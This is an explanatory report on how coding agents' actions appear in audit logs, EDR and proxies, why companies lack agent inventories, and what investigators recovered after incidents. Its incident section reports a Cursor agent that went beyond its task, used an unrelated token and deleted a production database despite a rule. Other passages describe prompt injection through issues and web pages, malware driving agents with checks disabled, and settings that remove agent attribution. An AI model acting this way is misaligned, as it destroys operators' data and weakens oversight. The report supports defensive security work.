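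Farrag and Saber found three fields in GitHub's list of audit events that are not defined there: `actor_is_agent`, `agent_session_id` and `actor_is_bot`. GitHub defines the first two on its separate page about agents, but they found no definition of `actor_is_bot` on either page. An analyst who uses that field to search for automated activity cannot tell from the documentation whether the results include Copilot, scripts the company wrote itself, or older tools that update software packages.

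The session ID may also appear in fewer events than GitHub's page for agents suggests. According to that page, the field appears when an event results from an agent session, but Farrag and Saber found it in the field list for only one event, the creation of a pull request. If that list is complete, the analyst could trace the pull request to a session but would need another way to link the agent's later actions to that session.

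Farrag and Saber's conclusion that a reader can distinguish an agent's event from a human's holds only when GitHub has information that an agent is acting. They give several examples of agents that appear under a person's account. When Claude Code replies to comments on a pull request, it posts under the engineer's GitHub name, and only a label in the text of the reply identifies the agent. Cursor lets an agent approve changes using the account of the person who configured the automation, until the team moves it to a shared account. They found no documentation that GitHub would mark such an approval as an agent's.

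GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but it may not show whether the reviewer approved the change or only left a comment, because its listed fields do not include that. GitHub keeps these events for 180 days, so a company that investigates a faulty change seven months later may have lost the record of the review. GitHub recommends copying the audit log to a SIEM for this reason.

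Records of git operations, such as copying a repository or pushing code to it, disappear much faster. Farrag and Saber report that GitHub keeps them for seven days and that enterprise customers can get them only through an API. If an agent copied a dozen private repositories and the company found out eight days later, it could no longer get the records from GitHub. It would have them only if it had already exported them.

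Farrag and Saber relied on what vendors have published and did not test what the logs contain in practice. Claims that something is undocumented are also easy to get wrong. Later readers refuted five of the eight such claims that the authors formally tested. The finding about `actor_is_bot` was not among those eight, but it is the same kind of claim and might also be wrong.

### Commit authors, trailers and signatures

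If the agent then fixes the deployment and commits the change, git creates a more lasting record. Every commit contains an author's name and email address, which git takes from its settings on the laptop, so when a local agent runs `git commit`, git normally records the engineer as the author. Both fields are plain text that anyone can edit.

Some agents identify themselves in a trailer, a line at the end of the commit message such as `Co-authored-by:` followed by a name. By default, Claude Code's trailer names the model used in the session. Farrag and Saber found three settings that together remove all of Claude Code's attribution. They also found that neither GitHub nor the git project defines a standard trailer for agents, so a company looking for agents' commits has to search for each vendor's wording. Even then, it will miss commits whose authors removed the trailer, and it may count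 some that an engineer wrote largely by hand.

Commits from Copilot's cloud agent, which name Copilot as the author, contain much better evidence. GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* announced another trailer, `Agent-Logs-Url`, which links to the full session logs. GitHub calls the link permanent, but a team can lose it by combining several commits into one before merging, because this creates a new commit whose message the team can edit.

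A digital signature is harder to forge than a name or a trailer, because the signer needs a private key. GitHub says that Copilot's cloud agent now signs every commit, and GitHub's website marks those commits "Verified". Cursor's cloud agents also sign their commits. According to Farrag and Saber, the badge confirms that a commit came from Cursor, but not whether a person or an agent wrote it.

A signed commit from an engineer's laptop may be the work of a coding agent. Many engineers set git to sign every commit automatically with a key that their SSH agent keeps unlocked. If a coding agent runs `git commit` with this setup, git signs the commit with the engineer's key, and GitHub can show it as "Verified". The signature proves that someone or something with access to the key created the commit, but a reader could easily take it as proof that the engineer wrote the code.

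### The shared ticket account and the test application

The ticket system can attribute the query in step 5 only to the team's shared account, so its logs don't name the engineer or the agent. If ten engineers use the same configuration, any of their agents could have sent the query, and so could a script that uses the key. The ticket system may record a network address, but engineers in the same office often share one. Many ticket systems log changes but not searches, in which case step 5 leaves no entry.

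*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a login standards body, explains why such records vary. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had not fully standardised how an MCP server signs in to the system behind it, so developers often built their own method. One server may use the engineer's account and another a shared key, so an analyst has to check how each server signs in before interpreting the name in the log.

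The engineers who built the internal deployment API decide what it records in step 6. A typical web service logs the time, the request's source address and path, a result code, and perhaps the name of the application. The analyst might see an entry for the test application that the token belongs to and assume that an automated test had run.

The analyst could use the address to correct that mistake. On a private network, each laptop usually has its own internal address, and the records of the company's VPN (the encrypted connection that remote staff use) can show who had that address at the time. The analyst could then trace the request to the engineer's laptop, even though the token identifies a test application. The log would still not show whether the engineer or the agent sent the request.

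### What EDR records on the laptop

EDR, the security software on the engineer's machine, often has the best existing evidence that an agent was involved. It records which program started which, in a process tree. For step 2, the tree might show that the terminal started `claude`, `claude` started a shell, and the shell started `aws` with the arguments `ecs describe-services`. CloudTrail does not record the first three programs. An analyst who finds this tree can be fairly confident that the agent ran the command.

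The process tree is less clear when the agent is an editor extension such as Cline. The editor starts both the extension and the built-in terminal where the engineer types commands. If the extension runs its commands in that terminal, they can have the same parent programs as the engineer's own.

EDR covers the six steps unevenly. In step 1, the client reads `.env` with its own file tool and starts no new program. Most EDR products focus on programs, network connections and file changes, so they would probably not record the read. If the agent ran `cat .env` instead, EDR would normally log the command, but not the secrets it printed. In step 5, the client starts the MCP server once, often at the beginning of the session, then sends it requests over a channel between the two programs. EDR can record the server starting and connecting to the ticket system, but may not show how many queries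 it made.

When an agent writes a Python script and runs it, EDR typically records the new file and a command such as `python check.py`. It may not keep the script's text, and it does not record every instruction that Python carries out.

EDR sometimes records credentials that the company would not want in its logs. In step 6, the agent might call the deployment API with `curl` and refer to the token as `$DEPLOY_TOKEN`. The shell replaces this name with the actual token before it starts `curl`, so the command line that EDR saves can include the token. If the company copies EDR records to its SIEM, everyone who can search that system may be able to read a working credential.

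### What proxies and secret scanners add

Many companies route employees' internet traffic through a proxy, a server that forwards requests and can log or block them. Almost all of this traffic is encrypted, but even without decrypting it, the proxy can usually record the time, the laptop or user, the name of the destination and the amount of data. For steps 2 to 5, its log would show connections to AWS, GitHub and the ticket system, but not whether the agent checked a status or deleted a service. Step 6 may not appear, because requests inside a private network often bypass the internet proxy.

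Some companies install their own certificate on each laptop, which lets the proxy decrypt traffic, inspect it and encrypt it again. The proxy could then record both the AWS request and the model call, including the engineer's question and the results the client sent back. No other log the analyst would normally have contains both. But they are separate records, and the AWS request contains no ID for the agent session, so the analyst would have to link them by time and content.

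Decryption also creates a new store of sensitive data, since the model call after step 1 contains everything in `.env`. Command-line tools often reject the company's certificate until someone configures them to accept it, and companies may exempt some destinations from inspection. Traffic from a vendor's cloud agent reaches the proxy only if the company has arranged to route it there.

Secret scanners search repositories, and sometimes laptops or chat messages, for text that looks like a password or key. Some also test whether the credential still works. A scanner that checks only repositories would miss the token in the example, because git ignores the `.env` file. One that checks the laptop could find the token and warn the company before an agent reads it, but its report wouldn't show whether any agent had read the file.

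### Do agents leave "no audit trail"?

The Hacker News published an article promoting Ceros, a Claude Code monitoring product from the security company Beyond Identity. The article claims that Claude Code "leaves no audit trail that the existing security infrastructure was built to capture".

Taken literally, this is wrong. CloudTrail records step 2 without special configuration, GitHub publishes an issue with a name and a time, and EDR can record the commands behind most of the other steps. The article itself describes a SIEM receiving an event after Claude Code has acted, so some system must have recorded the action.

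The article is more convincing about local activity. It argues that tools at the edge of the network cannot see what an agent does before a request leaves the laptop, and step 1 is a good example. But the other five steps all send requests to other systems, which can log them. A proxy can also block a request before it reaches its destination, not just record it.

South describes the problem more accurately, saying that agents "often act indistinguishably from users", and recommends tokens that identify the agent separately. In the example, the analyst might match the `aws` command in EDR with the CloudTrail entry a second later and establish that the agent made that call. This matching would fail for the `.env` file and be unreliable for the ticket query. The analyst would also lack the engineer's question, unless the company decrypts and stores its model calls.

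The missing question matters because it makes the six steps look like a routine investigation of a failed deployment. An analyst who recovered every step but not the question would see someone open a file of secrets, download configuration, and use another application's token to reach a deployment system. A thief, or an agent following hostile instructions hidden in a bug report, might do the same, and the service logs could be identical in all three cases.

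The table covers Claude Code running in a terminal on a laptop with EDR, at a company whose proxy does not decrypt traffic. It leaves out secret scanners because they do not record when a program uses a credential.

| Call | Log of the called system | EDR | Network proxy | Is the agent identifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read `.env` | None, because the file is on the laptop | Usually nothing | Nothing | No |
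| 2. Check the service's status on AWS | CloudTrail entry by default, under the engineer's identity | The `aws` command and the programs that started it | Connection to AWS | Through EDR only |
| 3. Download from S3 | CloudTrail entry only if the company logs data events | The `aws` command and the programs that started it | Connection to AWS | Through EDR only |
| 4. Open a GitHub issue | The issue itself, under the engineer's name | The `gh` command and the programs that started it | Connection to GitHub | Through EDR; GitHub may also receive a hint from `gh` |
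| 5. Query the ticket system | An entry for the team's shared account, if the system logs searches | The start of the MCP server, but not each query | Connection to the ticket system | Indirectly, because EDR shows that the client started the MCP server |
| 6. Call the deployment API | An entry for the test application, if the API keeps a log | The command, possibly including the token | Often nothing | Through EDR only |

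## Why companies do not know which agents are running

In the failed-deployment example, the analyst could search the EDR records for `claude` because they already knew which agent the engineer used. Otherwise, they would have had to search for every client that might be on the laptop, including editor extensions. An up-to-date inventory of agents would save that work, but most companies lack one. The Cloud Security Alliance, a security non-profit, ran a survey for the identity software company Strata and found that only 21% of organisations kept a real-time inventory of their agents. Another 32% had records that were not real-time.

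### What an inventory has to list

Microsoft's *80% of Fortune 500 use active AI agents* (2026) recommends a central registry of approved, third-party and unapproved agents. The registry should let a company see which agents exist, who owns them, what systems and data they access, and how they behave.

The registry needs to record more about coding agents than which products are in use. Two engineers may run the same version of Claude Code, one with the company's subscription and no MCP servers, the other with a personal account and a connection to the production database. The entry "Claude Code, approved" would not distinguish between them. Job titles are not much help either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how much autonomy they gave them in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained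 27.6% of the variation in their answers, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2.1%.

A usable inventory would therefore have an entry for each agent on each machine, with roughly these fields.

| Field | Example | Why the security team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Client and version | Claude Code, with its version number | Defaults and known flaws differ between versions |
| User | The engineer's company account | It is the name to search for in audit logs |
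| Device | A company laptop, with its serial number | EDR sorts its records by machine |
| Model provider and account type | Anthropic, personal subscription | It determines who receives the company's code and who may hold a record of the model calls |
| MCP servers | A ticket system, added by a project file | The agent may reach these systems with a shared account |
| Extensions | Cline, in the code editor | An extension can be an agent itself or give one more tools |
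| Hooks | A script that runs after each file edit | It runs automatically under the engineer's account |
| Reachable credentials | An AWS session, a GitHub token and a key in `.env` | They limit what the agent could damage |

A hook is a script that the client runs at a fixed point, such as before or after each tool call. Companies can use hooks to monitor an agent, but an unreviewed hook is also a risk.

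The last field is the hardest to keep current, because it changes whenever the engineer signs in to AWS or a session expires. The security team also needs to know what each credential permits. The inventory should not contain the credentials themselves, because anyone who broke into it could use them all.

### How agents stay off the list

Companies often learn about new software because someone has to pay for it or ask an administrator to install it. An engineer can usually start using a coding agent without doing either.

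Claude Code's installer puts the program in the engineer's home directory without needing an administrator's password. Engineers can often install Copilot's terminal version the same way with npm, the standard installer for JavaScript packages. A tool that reads only the operating system's list of installed applications may miss both. With the related command `npx`, an engineer can download and run a coding agent in one step, which leaves little more than a cached copy on the disk.

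Editor extensions are even easier to overlook. Cline is stored in one of the editor's folders, so a list of installed applications shows only the editor, which the company may have approved years ago. The editor's maker can also add an agent in an ordinary update, without anyone at the company choosing to install it.

An engineer can run an approved client under an unapproved account. If an engineer signs in to Claude Code with a personal subscription, the program on the laptop is the same one that colleagues use, but the engineer does not appear in the company's list of Claude users. The work will normally be missing from the vendor's session records for the company too.

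An engineer who uses their own API key to connect Cline to a model creates a similar gap. The provider bills the engineer, so the company receives no invoice. The engineer may later claim the cost as an expense, and finance departments sometimes discover agents from these claims before security teams do.

Coding agents that use models from a cloud provider are hard to notice because the company already has an account with the provider. An engineer with access to Amazon Bedrock can set a few environment variables to make Claude Code use it, and the charges then go on the company's usual AWS bill. CloudTrail records these model calls under the engineer's identity, but the company's own applications may make the same kind of call, so the entries do not prove that anyone is running a coding agent.

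Project files can change an agent that is already on the list. Claude Code looks for MCP servers in a file called `.mcp.json` in the project folder, and Cursor has an equivalent. When one engineer commits such a file, every colleague who downloads the latest code receives it. Claude Code asks the engineer before it uses a server from a project file, but the engineer has no reason to tell the security team what they chose. Project settings can also add hooks. An inventory could therefore be out of date within a day, even if nobody installed anything.

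### How often companies find unknown agents

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) found that 68% of respondents reported high confidence in their visibility into AI agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown agents in the past year. A Cloud Security Alliance press release (2026) adds that 41% had done so more than once.

The Alliance collected 418 responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling AI agents, commissioned the survey and helped write the questionnaire, but the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. Token has an interest in the result. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026), an article on Token's website, cites the 82% figure and then promotes a product that "automatically discovers and inventories every AI agent".

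The published summaries describe the 82% differently. According to the press release's headline, 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents. The text below it says that respondents had discovered previously unknown agents, which is a weaker claim because an agent is no longer unknown once the security team has found it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) counts any "AI agent or workflow" that security or IT did not previously know about. Simko counts agents and workflows created without the knowledge of security, IT or governance teams. An agent that IT set up two years ago and then forgot would fit the Alliance's description but not Simko's.

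Survey respondents most often found unknown agents in internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and on language model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Developer-created workflows and business software with built-in automation followed, at 40% each. Some of these agents were probably coding agents, but a customer-service product with an automated feature could also count, so the survey does not show how many companies have unknown coding agents.

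The two headline percentages also conflict less than they seem to. At least half of the respondents must have both expressed high confidence and found an unknown agent, which the Alliance treats as a mismatch between perception and reality. But a team with good discovery tools will find unknown agents and may reasonably feel more confident as a result, and some of the 18% who reported no discoveries may not have looked. The Alliance's distinction between two levels of visibility is more useful. A company may know enough about its agents for everyday operations without knowing whether it has found them all, and rules about approval or permissions do not affect the ones it has missed.

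The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Age of Autonomous Action*, a recruitment page that probably belongs to this survey, offered volunteers a chance to win gift cards for answering about 29 questions in five minutes, or roughly ten seconds per question. All of the roughly 270 respondents who reported an incident involving an agent also reported a business impact, which is hard to believe because security incidents are often minor. The survey is decent evidence that security teams commonly find agents they did not know about, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

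Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 people who run agents, and only 41 of them (20%) reported logging or auditing agent actions. More reported requiring approval or warnings before risky actions (63%) or restricting what their agents could access (53%). A security team that does not know about an agent therefore cannot count on the engineer to have kept a record of what the agent did.

The 20% figure does not measure how many companies have logs. About a third of the respondents were freelance or independent developers, who typically have no security team, and employees may not know what their companies collect. Some clients also save session transcripts automatically, and a developer who has never opened one might not count that as logging. Wu and colleagues recruited mainly through LinkedIn and the paid survey site Prolific, and kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing incomplete, duplicate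 and suspicious ones. They do not claim that the sample represents developers in general.

Of the respondents, 91.1% used at least two agents and 73.8% used at least three. A company whose 300 engineers had the same habits would have at least 795 combinations of engineer and agent, not counting second laptops or MCP servers. This total is somewhat too high for coding agents alone because it includes general chatbots used for coding. Even so, a company that approves one agent and lists that agent's users would probably miss most of the agents its engineers run.

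### How discovery works

Security teams have three main ways to look for agents they do not know about, and each misses agents that do not leave the evidence it relies on.

Scanning devices is the most informative method. A company's device management software or EDR can search each laptop for programs such as `claude`, folders such as `.claude` and `.cursor`, and known editor extensions. Configuration files can also reveal MCP servers, hooks and sometimes the type of account. A scan can fill in most of the inventory's fields, but one that copies whole configuration files will also collect any API keys engineers have put in them for MCP servers.

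Scans work from a list of known agents, so they miss new or renamed ones. They cover only machines that the company manages, which may exclude contractors' laptops. They may also miss agents inside containers, which engineers sometimes use to isolate an agent from the rest of the machine. A scan that searches files for model keys may miss a key that an engineer set only in a terminal window. Scans can also report agents that nobody uses, because configuration folders often remain after an engineer uninstalls them.

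Companies can also look for agents by reading sign-in grants. When an employee signs in to an outside service with a company Google or Microsoft account, the provider records which application received access and what it may do. An administrator could learn from these records that 40 employees had signed in to Cursor, and would not need to install anything on their laptops. Code hosts keep similar records of applications connected to a company's repositories, and these records can reveal cloud agents.

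An agent that uses a personal email address or an API key creates no such grant, and an agent that relies on inherited credentials doesn't need its own. In the failed-deployment example, the grant used for the GitHub issue belonged to `gh` and did not mention Claude Code. Grants also remain after people stop using an application, so they don't reliably show current use.

A company can also check its network traffic for connections to model providers without decrypting it. If a laptop contacts Anthropic's API every few seconds for an hour, some program on it is almost certainly using Claude, even if no scan recognises the program. However, the program might be a coding agent or an application the engineer is testing. Without decryption, the company also cannot tell whether the account is personal. If it decrypts the traffic, it can often check this by comparing the key in the request with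 its own keys.

The addresses can be misleading too. For Cursor, the log shows Cursor's own servers, whichever provider runs the model. Calls to Bedrock go to AWS, where engineers send a lot of other traffic. Laptops at home may bypass the company's network unless software on them routes their traffic through it.

The table shows what each method would typically find for six set-ups if the company manages the laptop and does not decrypt traffic.

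| Set-up | Device scan | Sign-in grants | Traffic to model providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with a personal account | The program and its settings | Nothing | Connections to Anthropic, as with a company account |
| Cline with the engineer's own key | The extension, if the scan covers editor folders | Nothing | Connections to the chosen provider |
| Claude Code through Bedrock | The program and possibly its Bedrock settings | No grant for Claude Code | Connections to AWS |
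| Copilot in the terminal with a model on the laptop | The program, and perhaps the model | A GitHub login, if the engineer uses one | No model calls |
| A Cursor cloud agent that the engineer starts from a phone | Nothing | Cursor's connection to the code host | Nothing |
| An MCP server from a project file | The file, if the scan covers project folders | A grant only if the server uses a company login | Nothing from the server itself, unless it calls a model |

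A company that combines all three methods would find some trace of every set-up in the table. It would still miss an agent on an engineer's own computer that uses a personal account and a home connection. If the company lets engineers reach its repositories from their own devices, that agent could copy and change the company's code.

### Restrictions and personal accounts

Some companies limit who may use coding agents. NDTV's *Goldman Sachs Restricts AI Coding Tools For Traders, Bankers*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, describes internal guidance that the bank updated in October 2026. Goldman had let bankers use Claude Code and GitHub's tools for work for months, and in July its chief information officer praised the software that traders and bankers had built with AI. The new guidance limits these tools to engineers and "strats", who combine trading, quantitative research and software engineering.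 A spokesperson said that after a period of experimentation, the bank gives tools to the people best suited to use them, and cited productivity and risk management among the factors. The report does not mention unknown agents as a reason.

The restriction should make some agents easier to spot. If a scan finds Claude Code on a trader's laptop, the security team no longer has to ask whether the trader had permission. But Goldman's 12,000 engineers can still use the tools, and they probably have far more access to code and production systems than traders do. The bank still needs to know which accounts, MCP servers and credentials the engineers' agents use.

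Companies can also enforce a restriction technically, but this is harder to do with engineers than with other staff. Many companies let office laptops run only approved programs. Engineers build and run new programs all day, so a strict version of this rule would stop them from working. A company can instead make Claude Code accept only logins from the company's organisation by using managed settings, which an administrator controls and the engineer cannot override. An engineer could still use a personal account with another client.

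Critics often argue that bans push employees towards personal accounts, where the company sees even less. This is plausible, particularly for people who already rely on a tool. According to Bloomberg's source, Goldman's decision frustrated some traders, who had used the tools to monitor client trading and model market changes. Bloomberg did not report that any of them switched to personal accounts, and any who did would have to enter confidential client data there.

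Personal accounts are common. The National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026) quotes Verizon's annual report on data breaches, in which 67% of users reached AI services through non-corporate accounts on company devices. The same report counts 45% of employees as regular AI users, "authorized or not". Verizon's press release for the report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes this 45% as using unapproved AI, but the report's wording also covers employees who had permission.

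Netskope, which sells software for monitoring and blocking cloud services, found less use of personal accounts. ITPro's *Generative AI data violations more than doubled last year* reports Netskope's finding that 47% of people who used generative AI did so through personal accounts, either exclusively or alongside company ones. Akamai's figure is 47.11%, but it is a share of companies' AI conversations rather than of users, so it does not confirm Netskope's result. All of these figures cover AI services in general, and the share among engineers who use coding agents could be quite different.

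The figures also don't show that bans are the cause. BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025* reports from the same Netskope research that nine in ten organisations block at least one generative AI application, which leaves few organisations without blocks for comparison. Use of personal accounts had also declined, which would be surprising if blocking strongly encouraged it. But companies were investing more in approved tools at the same time, and that may have outweighed any effect of the blocks.

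Other banks have given staff an approved alternative. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* reports that BNY runs more than 400 AI-enabled solutions on a platform it controls, and that the Japanese bank MUFG built its own alternative to Claude Code. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000 developers and holds them responsible for the code they commit. An approved tool gives the security team a list of users to start from, but none of these banks has published figures on whether its staff use personal accounts less. Goldman could test the argument by comparing traders' connections to AI services before and after October, but it would not see what they do on their own devices.

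## What investigators could reconstruct after incidents

After an incident, a security team usually starts from the damage and works backwards to an account, a machine and, if it can, an agent. Ganesan lists five incidents from 2025 and 2026 that involved coding agents or developers' credentials, but names no victim or damage for three of them. In one, an outsider planted instructions in a GitHub issue, and an agent that read them copied material from private repositories into a public pull request. In another, a crafted pull-request title made several agents on build servers leak secrets. The third entry groups several exploits, including repository settings files that bypassed agents' trust prompts. Some of these may have been researchers' demonstrations, and the descriptions are too short to show what any log contained.

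The other two are the Shai-Hulud worm and the compromise of Nx, a set of JavaScript packages. Several organisations published investigations of the Nx compromise, and one traced the theft into a single company's cloud account. The clearest case of a coding agent doing serious damage without an attacker happened at PocketOS, a small software company, and is not on Ganesan's list.

### The PocketOS deletion

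PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. A Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database, which was hosted on Railway, a cloud provider. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026.

Crane, the company's founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the company's test environment, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk). It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request. The deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete production data.

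The volume's backups appeared to have been deleted with it, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway eventually recovered the data, according to its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

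PocketOS discovered the deletion quickly enough for Crane to contact Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but Crane doesn't say what first revealed it. The published evidence consists of the command, which Crane and Abdelwahab both print, and an explanation the agent wrote afterwards. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab cites a log. Abdelwahab says the API executed the request as it would have executed one from a command-line tool or an automated build. Railway's records may therefore show only a valid token, and the evidence that an agent used it probably came from the Cursor session.

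The agent wrote an explanation that Crane calls a written confession, saying it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had broken a rule against destructive commands. This explanation is weak evidence of the cause because the model wrote it afterward, from the conversation in its context. It may describe the commands correctly but be wrong about why the agent ran them. The rule the agent quotes is also about destructive git commands, and the deletion was not a git command.

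Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited and that each was "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab says that Railway did offer tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but that this one had access to the whole account. He concedes that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have protected the database, because the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows, and a token for managing production domains may have needed access to production.

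Crane doesn't say which approval mode Cursor was in or whether anyone approved the command, so an outsider can't tell whether a person had a chance to stop the deletion. News coverage doesn't answer this either, because reports such as heise online's *AI agent deletes data* rely on Crane's account.

### The Nx compromise

Nx is a tool for building JavaScript software, with about six million installs a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, the public package registry. *S1ngularity*, the project's own account by Strumpflohner, reports that they had stolen the project's publishing token through a flaw in one of its automated GitHub workflows.

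Strumpflohner says the packages were available for four hours, which is right for the main package, but two smaller ones were up for almost 12. Fluid Attacks' *GHSA-cxm3-wv7p-598c nx*, a copy of the project's security advisory, lists them as published at 6:32 in the evening and removed by 6:20 the next morning.

When an engineer installed an infected version, a script ran under the engineer's account and collected environment variables, GitHub tokens and npm tokens. It also looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If the script found one, it started the agent with permission checks switched off and told it to list files that might be worth stealing. The script then used the engineer's `gh` login to create a public repository under the engineer's name and uploaded what it had found there.

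The agents contributed little to the theft. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) found that only 95 of the 366 systems with a targeted AI tool had produced the list of files. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the cloud security company Wiz, found that the AI step led to stolen files in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests it received, and almost a quarter of the attempts with Gemini failed because it could not read outside its working folder. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files taken through the AI step, while GitGuardian found 2,349 different secrets in all the stolen data, about half of them valid.

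The number of victims is uncertain. Ganesan repeats the statement in GitGuardian's summary that the secrets came from 1,079 developers' machines. But the body of GitGuardian's analysis counts 1,079 repositories, and Wiz notes that some users had more than one. Wiz puts the number of users with leaked secrets at over 1,700. Others may have run the malware without it uploading anything.

On 28 August, the attackers began using the stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 exposed repositories from at least 480 accounts, while GitGuardian counted 10,767. Many contained further passwords and keys.

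#### How the maintainers and the victims found out

Strumpflohner says the maintainers detected the attack because the malicious packages lacked signed provenance, a record of which build produced a package. He also thanks community members who alerted them. npm still let people install the packages without that record. The attackers had deleted the branches and workflow runs they used, so the maintainers had to work backwards from the stolen token.

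Affected companies often could not see the best evidence. GitHub recorded the creation of the public repository as a `repo.create` event in the security log of the engineer's account, and many of those accounts were outside the employer's control. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said they had not known they were affected. Wiz advises companies to search their own audit logs for `repo.create` events. This is worth doing, but a company that finds none may still have been affected.

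GitHub took the public repositories down, which limited further copying of the secrets but also removed the easiest way for victims to see what they had lost. The advisory copied by Fluid Attacks tells victims to ask GitHub support for the contents and to check the laptop for a file list that an agent may have left there.

The GitHub entry would name the engineer whether the engineer, an agent or the malware had run `gh`. EDR could have distinguished these cases, because a process tree shows whether an npm install script or the engineer's terminal started `claude`. None of the published accounts mentions a victim who used EDR this way.

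### From one developer's token to an AWS administrator

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes what the Nx theft led to at one unnamed company, which Google Cloud's incident response business, Mandiant, investigated. An employee had opened a code editor with an Nx plugin, which triggered an update and ran the malware. The malware stole the employee's GitHub token and published it, and later that day someone used the token to access the company's GitHub environment.

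Two days after the theft, a group that Google tracks as UNC6426 began exploring that environment and obtained the credentials of a service account. On the third day it used this account to get temporary AWS credentials, which was possible because AWS trusted the company's GitHub workflows to deploy software. The AWS role for those deployments could create other roles, so the attackers created one with full administrator access.

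They then copied files from S3, shut down production servers and databases, and made all the company's internal repositories public. The company detected the activity three days after the theft and contained it quickly. Google Cloud does not say what alerted the company or which logs Mandiant used. CloudTrail would normally have recorded the new role, but would have listed the copied files only if the company had enabled data events.

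The malware tried to use a coding agent on the employee's machine to look for files, but Google Cloud does not report that this produced anything useful. The attackers got to AWS with the GitHub token, which the malware had taken without the agent's help. Investigators would therefore have learned very little from the agent's activity about how the company lost its servers.

### The Copilot test

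Adversa AI's test of Copilot's terminal version, published in early October 2026, shows that a company might learn little after an outsider manipulates an engineer's agent. In the test, a file of production secrets left the machine in 28 seconds with no sign on the screen. GitHub declined to treat this as a vulnerability because the user had pointed the agent at untrusted content. Heaton concludes that customers are responsible for what their agents read and what those agents can reach while reading it.

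GitHub has a point, since the user had also switched on a mode that skips approval. But engineers often send agents to unfamiliar web pages to read documentation. The result also varied by model, and Adversa says that users with automatic model selection don't see which model is running. It is a lot to expect engineers to judge the risk without that information.

No company lost anything in the test, so there is no investigation to assess. If the same thing happened on an engineer's laptop, EDR or a proxy could probably show a connection to an unfamiliar server. Without decrypted traffic or a record of the session, the company might never learn that the connection carried the secrets file, and would then have no particular reason to replace the keys in that file.

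### Permission, manipulation and missing records

In the table, outside manipulation includes any action by an outsider that caused the agent or the credential to be misused. Missing records are gaps in what the victim or the public could find out.

| Case | Excess permission | Outside manipulation | Missing records |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | A token for managing domains could delete production volumes | None reported | The approval mode, and any approval of the command |
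| Nx | Any program the engineer ran could read and use the tokens | Malware took the tokens and started the agents itself | Evidence in personal accounts that employers could not see |
| Company breached through Nx | A deployment role could create an administrator | Attackers used the stolen token | The alert that revealed the breach, and the logs behind the findings |
| Copilot test | The agent could read production secrets and send them anywhere | A web page contained hostile instructions | Any sign of the transfer on the engineer's screen |

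Excess permission is the only cause that clearly contributed to all four cases, and removing it would have helped most. If the deployment role had not been able to create other roles, the attackers in the AWS case would have needed another way to become administrators, though they would still have had the developer's token and the company's code.

Manipulation took two different forms. In the Copilot test, hostile text redirected an agent that was working for the engineer. In the Nx attack, malware already running under the engineer's account used the agent as one more tool. A better-behaved model helps in both situations, but in the Nx attack it protects only the files that the malware could not find without help, and not the tokens, which the malware had already taken.

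Because records were missing, companies did not know that credentials had been stolen, and readers of PocketOS's account find it hard to tell whether the token, the approval settings or the model contributed most to the harm. The missing records did not start the harm in any of these incidents.

### Testing the four failure classes

Ganesan uses a finer division and identifies four classes of failure:

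- **Ambient bearer secrets** are credentials that the agent and other programs on the machine can read, and that work from anywhere.
- **In-agent controls** are safeguards that run inside the program they are meant to constrain.
- **Over-broad scope** means that credentials allow much more than the task needs and last much longer.
- **Missing attribution** means that services cannot tell an agent's actions from a person's, and that nothing links an action to whoever authorised it.

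Ambient secrets were a factor in every case. The PocketOS agent found its token in an unrelated file, and the Nx malware collected tokens that engineers had left where any program could read them. Overly broad permissions are most relevant to PocketOS and the AWS breach. They explain less about the Copilot test, because the researchers would have obtained the key even if its permissions had been narrow.

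The evidence on in-agent controls is mixed. At PocketOS, the rule against destructive commands was only an instruction to the model, and nothing enforced it when the agent sent the request. In the Nx attack, however, Claude's refusals and Gemini's folder restriction made many of the attempts fail, even though the malware had tried to switch the checks off. Wiz also found cases where Claude's mode for skipping permission checks did not start because the user had to approve it first. These controls were unreliable but stopped some thefts, which Ganesan's description of the class barely allows for.

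It is fair to say that the logs lack attribution, but that did not cause the harm in any of these cases. Ganesan's table gives a root cause for each of the paper's five incidents, and missing attribution is not among them. Knowing that an agent was sending the deletion request would have helped only if Railway had treated agents differently, for example by holding the request until a person confirmed it.

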